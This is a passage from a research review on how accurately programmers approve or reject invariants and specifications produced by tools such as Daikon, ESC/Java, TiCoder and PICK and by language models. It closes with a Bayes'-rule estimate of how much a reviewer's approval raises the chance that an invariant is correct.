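ESC/Java looks for errors that would make a running Java program fail, such as reading an array at a position that does not exist. It turns each method and its annotations into a logical formula, which is true if the method has no such errors and meets its annotations. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formula. ESC/Java checks each method separately and assumes that all the other annotations hold. When it checks `top` in `StackAr`, for example, it relies on the invariant that `topOfStack` is never less than −1, and it warns about any method that might break that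 invariant. ESC/Java can miss errors because it ignores arithmetic overflow and assumes that loops run at most once.

Some participants had only ESC/Java, while others also had Houdini, a tool that infers annotations. Houdini starts with a large set of candidates, such as comparisons between two fields or between a field and 0, −1 or `null`. It runs ESC/Java on them, deletes those that the checker cannot prove, and repeats, because the proofs of the remaining candidates may have relied on the deleted ones. It stops when every remaining candidate passes. The user never sees these annotations but gets fewer warnings. Houdini was not publicly available, so Nimmer and Ernst rebuilt it from published descriptions.

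The remaining participants received classes that already contained Daikon's output as annotations, which they could keep or delete. The researchers deliberately made this output poor, because with a good test suite Daikon infers annotations for these classes that ESC/Java can verify with almost no human work, which would have left little to study. One group's annotations came from the few example calls supplied with each class, and another's from slightly longer tests that a researcher wrote in three to five minutes. The *precision* of the output, the share of annotations that ESC/Java can verify, ranged from 0.37 to 0.83.

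The three classes, `StackAr`, `DisjSets` and `QueueAr`, came from Weiss's textbook. `DisjSets` records which items belong to the same group, and `QueueAr` is a queue stored in an array whose end wraps round to its beginning. The classes have 28 to 55 lines and need a minimum of 17 to 32 annotations. Each person had up to an hour to annotate each of two classes, and succeeded with a class if ESC/Java gave no warnings about it or about a short program that used it.

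Of the 39 people who took part, the researchers excluded five who had not followed the instructions and one who did not finish. Most were computer science graduate students, with nearly 12 years of programming experience on average, but none had used ESC/Java before. Nimmer (2002) reports 41 users in his master's thesis, *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications*, presumably because more people took part later.

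### How much the tools helped

Nobody finished `QueueAr`, so the researchers compared the tools on the other two classes. People finished these 33 percent of the time without a tool and 69 percent of the time with either Daikon or Houdini (p = 0.07).

The evidence for this doubling is fairly weak. The researchers treated any result below p = 0.10 as significant, and they had not expected to leave out `QueueAr`. The 33 participants made 66 attempts in all. If these were spread evenly over three classes and four conditions, only about 11 were unaided attempts at the two easier classes.

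Daikon's many wrong annotations did not slow people down or leave them with significantly more wrong annotations at the end. On average, 98 percent of the annotations in people's final versions were verifiable for `StackAr` and `DisjSets`, and 87 percent for `QueueAr`. On the two easier classes, people with a tool had written 95 percent of the annotations they needed, compared with 76 percent for people without one. Daikon's users expressed about 1.5 times as many correct properties as the task required, and everyone else about 1.3 times.

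Nimmer and Ernst do not report a detection rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that Daikon adds 100 annotations to `StackAr` and ESC/Java can verify 54 of them, as with the example calls. Someone who keeps all 54 and ends with a precision of 98 percent must have removed 45 of the other 46. The students who judged Daikon's invariants on paper in 2012 caught only about half of the incorrect ones.

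In the interviews, most people who received Daikon's output said removing incorrect annotations was easy, though some complex ones took a while to judge. About half said the output was certainly helpful, often because it showed them the notation and gave them an idea of what to look for. About a third were frustrated by the amount of output.

Houdini was less popular. Of its 14 users, three liked it, five noticed no effect and six disliked it, mainly because it was slow and they could not tell what it was doing. Its users wrote about half of the method annotations that Houdini would have supplied. Because Houdini hid its proposals, users did not have to judge them, but they were also unsure which properties it had already covered.

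### What the checker settles and what it leaves open

The programmers could remove wrong annotations easily because ESC/Java flagged them. Nimmer gives an example with another small stack class. The tests pushed objects of several types but popped only strings, so Daikon inferred a false postcondition about strings for `pop`, and ESC/Java warned that it might not hold. A user then has to understand one suspicious statement, whereas the students in 2012 had to find the suspicious statements among about a hundred.

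The task also limited the harm from one of the two errors, rejecting a true annotation. Deleting such an annotation had no effect unless the proof needed it, in which case a new warning appeared. Participants in the classification experiments got no such feedback after a false rejection.

ESC/Java also warns about true statements that it cannot prove, so a warning does not show that an annotation is false. People then have to work out what else to add, and they struggled with this. `QueueAr` needs complicated invariants about how the queue wraps round, and nobody completed them.

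Some users believed a false invariant about the `DisjSets` class and spent time trying to prove it. Each item in this class can point to a parent, and in Daikon's tests the parent always had a lower number than the child. The participants also had the textbook's diagrams, which showed the same pattern. These users evidently took the warnings as a sign that the proof was incomplete, not that the invariant was false. The checker prevented them from finishing with the false invariant in place, but did not make them better at recognising it.

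ESC/Java also checks annotations only against the code and against one another. For example, it should warn about two postconditions of StackAr's `top`, which fail if a caller pushes `null`. A user can either delete them or add a precondition that `push` never receives `null` and an invariant that every item in the stack is non-null. With those additions, ESC/Java should be able to prove both postconditions, and would warn only about callers that might push `null`. If the calling program never does, all the warnings disappear. Both responses complete the task, but they describe different stacks, and only someone who knows what the class is for can choose between them.

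An annotation that records a bug can pass in the same way. Nimmer acknowledges this limit but thinks it is less harmful than it seems, because a nearly correct program's specification will be close to the intended one and the programmer can correct the rest. The study did not test whether programmers can do this. The classes were textbook code in which the researchers had already fixed a known bug, and the goal was only to show that the code would not crash.

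### Developers choosing contracts for their own code

Developers who know a project well might judge its invariants better than strangers do. In *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (2014), Schiller, Donohue and colleagues showed two developers the invariants Daikon had inferred about their own software. Both developers used Code Contracts, Microsoft's library for writing contracts (preconditions, postconditions and class invariants) in languages such as C#.

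The researchers first counted how often developers used such contracts unprompted in 90 open-source projects. Of the 43,823 contracts they found, 73 percent only checked that data was present, for example that an argument was not `null`. They then built an add-in for the developers' usual editor that listed Daikon's invariants for each method. The developer could insert an invariant as a contract or as documentation, or dismiss it as false or as an implementation detail. Each developer used the add-in for about an hour and then gave an interview.

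The first developer worked on Mishra Reader, a news feed reader. He inserted 13 contracts and marked 28 as false. Eleven of the 13 required that something not be `null`. Eight of the 28 required that a value never change. These eight came from limited test runs. For example, the researchers had used only one username and password. He said he relied on intuition and his knowledge of the project. When an invariant involved an object's fields, he often lacked the context to judge it and had to read the source code of the whole class. He suggested that the tool show the values behind each proposal.

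He also left out contracts that he believed to be true. He wanted contracts only on public methods, which other code can call, and he worried about slowing the program down and cluttering the code.

The second developer worked on Sando, a search engine for source code. He inserted 35 contracts and marked none as false. One was wrong, a precondition that a certain piece of text is always the same, and he did not remove it. For preconditions, he asked himself how other people could misuse the method, and for postconditions, how his own code might fail now or in a later version. These questions help find useful contracts, but they do not lead a reviewer to look for cases where a proposed contract is false.

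The two developers had an easier task than the people in the classification experiments. Daikon had inferred roughly 6,000 contracts for each of the two components, and each developer acted on about 40. They could pick the ones they were sure of and ignore the rest, and most of their picks were simple checks for missing data. Even so, one developer accepted a contract that held only because of the particular tests used, a kind of invariant the other had dismissed eight times. Two developers are too few to show how often developers make mistakes, and the researchers had no answer key that would have revealed other errors.

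Schiller and colleagues also criticise the 2012 experiment for removing the preconditions. They argue that this made it hard for the students to work out which values a method might receive, and so to judge its postconditions. Removing the preconditions probably did make the task harder and less natural. A student who assumed that callers would pass sensible values would have accepted some postconditions that fail only on unusual calls. But this can't be the whole explanation for the low detection rate, since the programmers who judged a language model's assertions had a description of each function and did no better.

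### Promoting observations to assertions in Agitator

Working programmers faced the same decision when they used Agitator, a commercial Java testing tool from Agitar Software. Tao Xie, who had proposed a similar technique with David Notkin, dates Agitator's announcement to 2 March 2004.

*From Daikon to Agitator* (Boshernitsan, Doong and Savoia, 2006) explains how Agitator works. The programmer selects a class and clicks a button. Agitator creates objects of that class, calls their methods with a wide range of inputs, and lists relationships that held every time, called *observations*. If an observation reveals a bug, the programmer fixes the code and runs the tool again. If it describes what the method should do, the programmer ticks a box to turn it into an assertion, which Agitator checks on every later run.

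For a method that returns the larger of two numbers a and b, Agitator might observe that the result is at least a and at least b. Both observations are correct, but neither requires the result to be one of the two numbers, and the programmer still has to notice that this requirement is missing.

Several of Agitator's design choices make the decision easier. It displays observations as ordinary Java expressions, keeps separate lists for normal results and for each kind of exception, and shows sample inputs beside them. The word "observation" also avoids suggesting that a statement is correct, much as Honfi and Micskei later proposed for generated tests. On later runs the tool tries to break assertions, so the programmer may see a wrong one fail and can then reconsider it. This exposes only assertions that do not hold for the code, not those that match its buggy behaviour.

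Boshernitsan and colleagues state that the tool leaves the test oracle problem to the programmer. Their account of the workflow gives no figures for how many observations programmers wrongly promoted, and the tool's commercial sale is little evidence of how often this happened. A later product, AgitarOne, relied less on programmers' approval. It generates tests that record what existing code does and flags any difference after a change, according to ADTmag's *Agitar Unveils Improved Java Test App* (2007). A programmer using such tests has to decide only whether a change was intended, not whether the recorded behaviour was right.

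### High ratings for specifications from language models

Researchers who build specification generators often ask people to rate the output. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for a tool in which GPT-3.5 writes specifications for Java programs. A verifier checks each attempt, and the model uses any error messages to try again. If this fails, the tool tries small changes to the specification, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", to find a version that passes. The tool produced specifications that passed the verifier for 279 of 385 programs.

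Fifteen doctoral students with expertise in Java rated specifications for 15 programs on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each came from. SpecGen's specifications averaged 4.54, close to the 4.83 for those written by experts. Daikon's and Houdini's both averaged 2.32.

These ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a false specification, because they probably saw none. The researchers used only programs for which all three tools produced specifications that passed the verifier, so everything the students rated was true of the code, barring faults in the verifier. The students were judging how fully each specification described the program, and Daikon and Houdini scored low because their statements were trivial. The programs also did simple things, such as swapping two numbers or computing an absolute value.

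The same group later ran a study with more difficult material. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that generates specifications for larger C programs. They compared it with SpecGen and two other tools based on language models, AutoSpec and Preguss, on 50 files from 14 open-source projects. For the rating study, they chose one function from each project. Seventeen graduate students trained in the specification language rated five specifications for each function, one from each tool and one written by hand. They judged how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was intended to do.

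The table shows the average ratings alongside precision and recall, which the researchers measured on all 50 files using a verifier. Precision is the share of generated statements that the verifier accepted when inserted into a fully specified program. Recall is the share of the handwritten specifications that the generated ones covered.

| Source of the specification | Precision | Recall | Helps understanding (1–5) | Captures intent (1–5) |
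|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 67% | 16% | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 94% | 31% | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 83% | 60% | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 97% | 76% | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Written by hand | – | – | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The students' two ratings did not differ significantly between the SpecSyn, SpecGen and handwritten specifications. Ma and colleagues conclude that people find SpecSyn's specifications as accurate as the handwritten ones. But the students rated SpecGen's about the same, although the verifier had rejected 17 percent of SpecGen's statements across the benchmark and only 3 percent of SpecSyn's.

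Across the four tools, ratings for capturing intent rise with recall but not with precision. Preguss's specifications contained far fewer false statements than SpecGen's but were rated a full point lower, apparently because they left more out. Raters may have rewarded specifications for covering a lot, whether or not every part was true. This explanation is tentative because there are only four tools and the measurements cover many more functions than the 14 that the students saw. The SpecGen specifications for those 14 may have contained few errors.

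Even if the researchers had known which of the rated specifications were wrong, the mean rating would not have shown whether people noticed. Suppose that 90 of 100 specifications are right and 10 are wrong. A rater who misses every error and gives everything a 5 produces a mean of 5.0, while one who catches every error and gives those ten a 1 and the rest a 5 produces a mean of 4.6, so the less careful rater makes the tool look better. To measure detection, researchers would have to include specifications they knew to be wrong and report their ratings separately.

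## Experiments on aids to judgement

The aids tested so far have done little to improve people's judgement. Written comments did not improve programmers' accuracy, drawing a robot's possible paths made no measurable difference, and a static checker helped mainly by finding the suspicious annotations itself. Researchers have had better results when they asked people to judge one missing fact, one test or one example of behaviour instead of a general statement. Others have built tools that discard wrong invariants before anyone reads them, and have evaluated these tools on programs, not on people.

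### Asking only for the missing fact

When a static checker cannot prove an assertion, it reports a possible error. The programmer then has to find out whether the assertion can fail or the checker just can't prove it. This is much like judging an inferred invariant, because the programmer must decide whether a statement always holds. The checker has usually worked out much of the answer, but the programmer can't see that work and has to start again.

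In 2012, Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, described a way to compute exactly what the checker is missing and ask the programmer only about that. Here is their example, rewritten in Python, where n is never negative:

```
def foo(flag, n):
    k = 1
    if flag:
        k = n * n
    i = 0
    j = 0
    while i <= n:
        i = i + 1
        j = j + i
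    z = k + i + j
    assert z > 2 * n
```

The assertion always holds, but a checker that only approximates loops and multiplication can't prove it. Suppose the checker has established that k is at least 0 and that i is greater than n after the loop. Then k + i is at least n + 1, so z is greater than 2n as long as j is at least n. The checker therefore asks whether j is always at least n after the loop. The programmer can see that j never decreases and that the last pass adds n + 1 to it, so the answer is yes. This settles the report without the programmer having to think about `flag`, k or z.

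Logicians call this search for a missing premise *abduction*. Let I stand for everything the checker has established and φ for the condition under which the assertion holds. The tool looks for a statement Γ that does not contradict I and that, together with I, implies φ. Many statements would do, including φ itself, so the tool looks for one that is as weak as possible and involves as few variables as possible. In the example, "j is at least n + 1" is also true and would also complete the proof, but it is stronger than necessary.

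The tool also looks for a fact that would prove the assertion can fail, in this case that i + j can be negative when `flag` is off. It asks whichever of the two questions should be easier to answer. A "yes" settles the report, while a "no" gives the tool a new fact that it uses to work out another question. Programmers can also answer "I don't know". Because people find compound statements hard, the tool splits them up where it can, for example by asking about each half of an "and" separately. If someone answers "no" every time, the last question may be as hard as the original assertion.

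### How much the questions helped

Dillig and colleagues tested the method on 56 professional programmers, hired through the freelance marketplace oDesk for $40 each. They excluded those who got any of three simple control questions wrong, which left 49. Each programmer judged reports on 11 C programs of 66 to 363 lines, each with one assertion. Five of the programs came from open-source software and six from the researchers' own test suite. The assertion could actually fail in five of the 11. For each program, participants were randomly assigned either to judge the report unaided or to answer one to three questions from the tool.

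The first two rows of the table are averages of the published figures for each program.

| | Unaided | With the tool's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the assertion always holds (6 programs) | 32% | 90% |
| Right when the assertion can fail (5 programs) | 34% | 89% |
| Wrong answers, all programs | 51% | 7% |
| "I don't know", all programs | 16% | 2% |
| Average time per report | 293 seconds | 55 seconds |

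This is the largest gain from any aid described so far, and it appears on all 11 programs. The questions increased the recognition rate and the detection rate about equally.

One program came from `chroot`, a standard Unix utility. To judge its assertion without the tool, a programmer has to keep track of four possible return values of a library function and the conditions for each. Only 25 percent of the programmers were right, and one of the researchers needed about half an hour. With the tool, programmers had to decide whether one variable is always greater than zero after a loop. They could tell from three lines of code, and 92 percent were right.

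The tool's question about `chroot` concerns an invariant, a claim that something is always true at a certain point. People can therefore judge invariants well when the statement is short and the relevant code is close by. The students who judged Daikon's invariants in 2012 often had short statements too, but the evidence was spread over a whole class.

Without the aid, only about 39 percent of those who gave a verdict were right, which is suspiciously low because guessing would get about half right. The researchers included only programs that their checker could not decide, and some of these may mislead readers at first glance. The freelancers were also paid a fixed fee, so they had little reason to spend long on each report. The gain from the aid might therefore be smaller on ordinary code or with more motivated reviewers.

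The method also needs a checker that can analyse the program, and Staats and colleagues found none that worked on their Java classes. The tool relies entirely on the programmer's answers, so one mistaken "yes" closes a report wrongly. The questions concern only what the code does, not whether the assertion expresses the right requirement.

### Approving tests to choose between programs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied TiCoder, an aid that asks programmers about their intent. A language model writes several versions of a function and several tests from a programmer's English description. TiCoder runs every test on every version and shows the programmer the test that divides the versions most evenly. The programmer replies that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the description doesn't cover the case. TiCoder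 then discards the versions that contradict the answer and may show another test.

In an example from *Intent Formalization*, a programmer asks for the elements that two lists share. The description doesn't say what to do with repeated values, so some versions keep the repeats. A test that exposes the difference might look like this:

```
assert shared([5, 5, 1], [5]) == [5, 5]
```

If the programmer rejects the test, TiCoder discards the versions that return `[5, 5]`. The test supplies such a list, whereas readers of the function `common` had to think of one themselves, and most overlooked this case.

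To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many of the model's versions of the code pass it and how many fail, and divides the smaller number by the larger. With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, and one that all five pass scores 0. The programmer therefore spends time only on tests where the versions disagree. But if all five versions share a misreading, a test that reveals it also scores 0, so the programmer will probably never see that test.

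Fifteen people took part in the main experiment, after a pilot with three others. *Intent Formalization* describes all 15 as professional developers, but in the study's own list six worked in industry and nine in academia. Each did three short Python tasks, one with each of three assistants. For every task, GPT-3.5 supplied four faulty versions, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say which version was correct, if any, and could run the code. One assistant showed all five versions without tests. Another first showed two tests to approve or reject. The third showed two tests without their expected results, which participants had to type in.

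| | No tests | Approve or reject two tests | Type in two expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Approving or rejecting tests doubled the share of correct answers (p = 0.001). The gain from typing in results was not significant. Both ways of using tests made the work feel significantly easier, but neither significantly changed how long it took. The time spent on a task was almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct (correlation 0.016).

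With 15 people, the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 44 points. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 15, so they may be estimates from the statistical model. The design doesn't show why the tests helped. They gave people concrete cases to think about, but they also removed one or two of the faulty versions, so people who judged the tests correctly had only three or four versions left to examine. The researchers had also checked beforehand that the tests would eliminate some versions, whereas in ordinary use that depends on which tests the model writes.

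In one task, the function should return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of the participants who had to supply the answer themselves typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have noticed the error if the test had given 3 as the answer. So participants may have approved the correct test partly because they were inclined to accept the answer they were shown, rather than because they understood the function.

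Participants did reject wrong tests in another task. The function was supposed to accept only lowercase letters, but one test passed only if it accepted `Hello_world`. Everyone who could approve or reject this test rejected it. However, that mistake is much more obvious than most of those in the invariant experiments.

A wrong answer does more harm in TiCoder than in ordinary review, because it removes every correct version. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test. They also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. One answer from this user raised the share of problems GPT-4 solved at the first attempt from 67 to 82 percent on one standard collection of short Python problems, and from 61 to 76 percent on another. They describe these figures as an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

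### Choosing between specifications by example

An approved test rules out wrong programs. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to specifications, with a tool called PICK. It works for regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), access-control policies (rules about who may do what) and linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation that students and researchers often misread.

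Their opening example is a request for a pattern that checks dates in the form day-month-year. GPT-5 replied with this:

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

The pattern puts the month first, so it rejects 31-12-2024. Few people would notice this by reading the pattern, but anyone who saw that date marked "rejected" would know something was wrong.

PICK obtains about four candidates, either from language models or by altering a candidate in ways that match known misunderstandings. It computes examples that some candidates allow and others don't, and shows them two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it "unsure". Accepting an example counts in favour of every candidate that allows it and against every candidate that doesn't. Rejecting one counts against every candidate that allows it, but not in favour of the others. Two votes against a candidate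 eliminate it, and the winner needs at least one vote in favour, so a candidate can't win just because the others were eliminated.

For instance, suppose a user wants a formula for "red is on exactly once", and the candidates are the two from the LTL surveys:

```
eventually(Red and next(always(not Red)))
(not Red) until (Red and next(always(not Red)))
```

Both formulas allow a sequence in which red comes on once, but only the faulty one, at the top, allows red to come on, go off and come on again. If PICK showed these two sequences, the user would accept the first and reject the second. The user could then eliminate the faulty formula with one more rejection, say of a sequence with three flashes, without knowing what "until" means.

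Prasad and colleagues tested PICK in controlled studies in all three notations. It made people significantly more accurate with regular expressions and access-control policies, and with LTL it enabled novices to do as well as people trained in the notation. It also helped people notice when none of the candidates was right. Participants in the robot experiments had to draw the examples themselves, but PICK computes them, so the user only has to decide whether the behaviour is wanted.

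People still make mistakes with concrete examples. In early trials with regular expressions, one vote eliminated a candidate, and a large share of participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two votes reduced that share by an average of 27 percent. Some of these participants may have judged examples carelessly, and others may not have had a settled idea of what they wanted.

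PICK's method does not extend to ordinary code because the software must be able to work out whether two candidates mean the same thing and, if not, produce a case where they differ. That is possible for regular expressions, but no procedure can do it for arbitrary Python assertions. A tool for those has to run the candidates on many inputs, as TiCoder does, and may not find one that exposes a difference. As with TiCoder, examples that separate the candidates may never reveal a mistake they all share. Users can add their own examples, but they have to think of one that reveals the mistake.

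### Comments that a verifier has checked

Invariants can also be checked automatically, so that programmers don't have to judge them. *Viverra* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a C program together with assertions about it. Automatic verifiers check the assertions, and the programmer sees only those that pass, as comments in English. In a small study, crowd workers answered questions about code more accurately and quickly with these comments than without them.

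In the experiment by Kaufman and Murali, by contrast, comments did not help, but the tasks were different. Their programmers had to decide whether an assertion was correct, and some of the comments described it inaccurately. The crowd workers had to understand a program and could rely on what the comments told them about it. The results suggest that true statements about code help people understand it, but they are not evidence that people can tell which statements are true.

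*Viverra* limits its guarantee to a version of the program with bounded execution, so a checked comment could still be false for a longer run. If the model generated a program that doesn't do what the user requested, the comments may still describe that program accurately.

### Filtering invariants before people see them

A tool can also look for counterexamples itself and pass on only the invariants it does not refute. *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes iDiscovery, a system that does this for Daikon. iDiscovery adds each of Daikon's invariants to the program as an assertion. It then applies *symbolic execution*, which follows the program's paths with symbols in place of actual values and collects the conditions that lead down each path. A solver looks for inputs that satisfy those conditions, including the condition that an assertion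 is false. iDiscovery runs the original program on the new inputs and gives the results to Daikon, which drops the invariants they contradict. The cycle repeats until the list of invariants stops changing.

One of the programs controls an aircraft's wheel brakes and takes the pedal position as an input. The original tests used positions 0 to 5, enough to reach every branch of the pedal-handling code. The table shows what happened to the invariants that compared the pedal position with a fixed number.

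| Round | New pedal positions | What Daikon then inferred about the pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | at least 0; less than 100 |
| 1 | −1000, 100 | at most 100 |
| 2 | 101 | nothing |

The number 100 is the value of an unrelated variable in the program, and Daikon reported the invariant only because that value was larger than every pedal position in its data. Removing this coincidental invariant took two rounds, because once the pedal had reached 100, Daikon replaced "less than 100" with the weaker "at most 100".

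iDiscovery refuted 148 of the 207 invariants that Daikon inferred for one version of an aircraft collision-avoidance program, or 72 percent. It refuted 96 of 269 (36 percent) for a model of the Apollo lunar module's autopilot and 13 of 55 (24 percent) for an altitude switch. It never needed more than four rounds. These gains came on top of good tests, because the researchers had already used symbolic execution to generate the initial ones.

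At first, the system did not finish analysing the altitude switch or the autopilot within 20 hours. Zhang and colleagues changed it to check one assertion at a time and stop after finding one counterexample to each. With both changes, symbolic execution took less than half an hour for each program. However, the autopilot model has only 2,600 lines, and the number of paths grows quickly with program size.

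An invariant that survives the search is still unproven, since the search may have missed a counterexample. New tests can also lead Daikon to propose new invariants, and the researchers did not check whether these were correct. In the main experiments, each program had at most two of these by the end.

This study had no human participants, but it bears on the experiments with people because the answer key for the 2012 experiment came largely from the same kind of search. Before the students saw the list, a tool could have removed every invariant that the researchers' random tests refuted. Reviewers would then have fewer wrong invariants to catch, although the remaining ones would probably be harder to refute.

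The filter rejects an invariant only when running the code produces a counterexample, so no input would make it reject an invariant that records a bug.

A filter can also discard an invariant that correctly describes what the programmer intended. A search that tried `push(null)` would refute the two postconditions of StackAr's `top`, even if the class's author meant a `null` result to signal an empty stack. The filter would then delete the postconditions, which are evidence of a defect. A tool might do better to show the programmer the input and ask whether the invariant or the code is wrong. That question is about intent and comes with a concrete case, much like those in TiCoder and PICK.

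### Proposals from 2026

*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a prototype called Foundry, in which a language model proposes how the parts of an application should react to one another. A checker rejects any proposal that violates a required invariant or conflicts with scenarios the user has classified. The model also suggests scenarios, so the user does not have to write all of them. This approach resembles PICK, but its benefit would depend on whether the model suggests the scenarios that matter.

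*Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) proposes that AI-generated software should come with a structured justification of why it is adequate, parts of which a machine can check. The approach is meant for software that is too difficult to verify completely. A person would still have to judge the remaining parts, which probably concern intent.

Kaufman and Murali suggest using an assertion's complexity to warn reviewers, since the incorrect postconditions in their data were slightly more complex than the correct ones. The difference was so small that a warning based on complexity alone would flag many correct assertions and miss many incorrect ones, and reviewers might soon learn to ignore it.

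## How much an approval raises the chance of correctness

A programmer who relies on an invariant that somebody else approved needs to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the recognition and detection rates and also on the *base rate*, the share of proposals that are correct before anyone reviews them. If all of a tool's proposals were correct, for example, every approved one would be correct too, however careless the reviewer.

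### Base rates

The base rate of correct invariants from Daikon depends heavily on the tests. At the high end, Nimmer (2002) reports that the static checker ESC/Java could verify 96 percent of the 554 invariants Daikon produced.

In *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009) ran Daikon on 25 classes written in Eiffel, a language whose programmers routinely write contracts, and compared more than 19,500 inferred clauses with the programmers' own. Daikon produced about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers but found only about 60 percent of the clauses they had written. Around a third of the inferred clauses were incorrect or irrelevant. Staats and colleagues cite a more favourable average from the same study, 90 percent correct with a range from 40 to 100, but it is for large test suites. It is compatible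 with the other figure because a clause can be correct and still irrelevant.

The rates are much lower in large projects. Hellendoorn and colleagues judged 32 percent of Daikon's invariants valid in C# projects, or 43 percent if the irrelevant ones are left out. They judged 27 percent of preconditions valid, compared with 36 percent of postconditions, presumably because a precondition describes how a method is called and the tests call it in only some of the possible ways. In the Java projects that Arvan and colleagues sampled, only 24 percent of Daikon's invariants held beyond the tests.

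For language models, the base rate of correct specifications depends on whether the code is correct. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions, each with a description of what it should do, and asked them to add whatever the verifier VeriFast needed for a proof. The descriptions were in English or in VeriFast's notation. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that 92 percent of the preconditions and postconditions kept the described behaviour. Only 31 percent of the functions passed the verifier, but nearly all the errors in a sample of failures came from poor knowledge of VeriFast, such as its syntax. The 92 percent figure is favourable because the programs were known to be correct and some inputs already contained formal contracts that the models only had to preserve.

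*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* covers the harder case, in which the three models were not told that the programs accompanying the English requirements were faulty. The 903 C programs were wrong answers that people had submitted to programming contests, so a specification that follows the requirement should fail verification. For only about a quarter of the programs did each model write a specification that was both valid in form and faithful to the requirement.

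A reviewer would never see specifications with invalid syntax, so the base rate should exclude them. GPT-5.5 wrote 727 valid specifications. The researchers classified 235 as faithful, 156 as wrong, 27 as following the faulty code and 6 as too weak, and could not classify the other 303. Of the classified specifications, 55 percent were faithful, and the share was almost the same for the two other models. Depending on how many of the unclassified ones were faithful, the true share for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 32 to 74 percent.

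The specifications that followed the faulty code made up 4 percent of the valid ones for GPT-5.5, 7 percent for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 10 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. On programs without branches or loops, the shares were 10, 15 and 25 percent. These are probably undercounts, because the researchers counted a specification only if the verifier had proved it. Many of those they classified as wrong had failed in the verifier but accepted most of the program's wrong answers when run on test cases. The labels are also rough, because they came from an automatic procedure that agreed only moderately with the researchers' own judgement of 150 specifications (kappa between 0.51 and 0.57).

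### What one approval adds

Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 invariants, of which 900 are correct. A reviewer judges them with the average rates that Kaufman and Murali measured, a recognition rate of 73.9 percent and a detection rate of 49.0 percent. The reviewer would then sort the invariants like this:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 665 | 51 | 716 |
| Rejected | 235 | 49 | 284 |

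Of the 716 approved invariants, 665 are correct, so approval raises the chance of correctness from 90 to 93 percent. Of the 284 rejected invariants, only 49 (17 percent) are wrong, so a rejection at this base rate is usually a mistake.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. With b for the base rate, R for the recognition rate and D for the detection rate:

chance that an approved item is correct = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × (1 − D))

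The next table applies the rule to the base rates above, and to the 50 percent that Kaufman and Murali used in their experiment.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Correct, if approved | Wrong, if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Nimmer | 97% | 7% |
| 90% | Polikarpova and colleagues, large test suites | 93% | 17% |
| 65% | Staats and colleagues, StackAr | 73% | 51% |
| 55% | GPT-5.5 on faulty programs, classified specifications | 64% | 61% |
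| 50% | Kaufman and Murali | 59% | 65% |
| 43% | Hellendoorn and colleagues, relevant invariants only | 52% | 72% |
| 24% | Arvan and colleagues | 31% | 86% |

In this table, an approval raises the chance that an invariant is correct by at most 9 percentage points. About two-thirds of approved invariants from the Java projects in the last row would still be wrong.

An approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by R / (1 − D), which is 0.739 / 0.51, or about 1.45. A base rate of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, which an approval raises to about 13 to 1, or 93 percent. The multiplier is the same at every base rate, so it measures how much information an approval gives. The 2012 students' averages of 74 percent for R and 54 percent for D give a multiplier of 1.6.

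The factor depends more on the detection rate than on the recognition rate. A reviewer who recognised every correct invariant but missed 51 percent of the wrong ones would have a factor of only 1.96. If the recognition rate stayed at 73.9 percent and the detection rate rose to 90 percent, the factor would be 7.4. The programmers who answered Dillig and colleagues' questions about static checkers' reports had a recognition rate of 90 percent and a detection rate of 89 percent. Those rates give a factor of 8.2, which would raise the chance of correctness from a base rate of 90 percent to nearly 99 percent. The programmers' task was different, but the comparison shows how much a good aid could raise the factor.

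If R is less than 1 − D, reviewers accept wrong items more often than correct ones, and an approval lowers the chance that an item is correct. This may happen for some functions. For the five functions in Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, the survey results give factors of 3.3 for `any_int`, 1.5 for `choose_num`, 1.03 for both `common` and `match_parens`, and 0.93 for `has_close_elements`. Each factor is based on so few answers that 0.93 is not clearly below 1. But an approval seems to be useful evidence of correctness for some functions and almost none for others, and a user who sees only the approval can't tell which case applies.

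### Specifications with many clauses

A specification usually has several clauses, and one wrong clause can make the whole specification wrong. If each of 20 clauses has a 90 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

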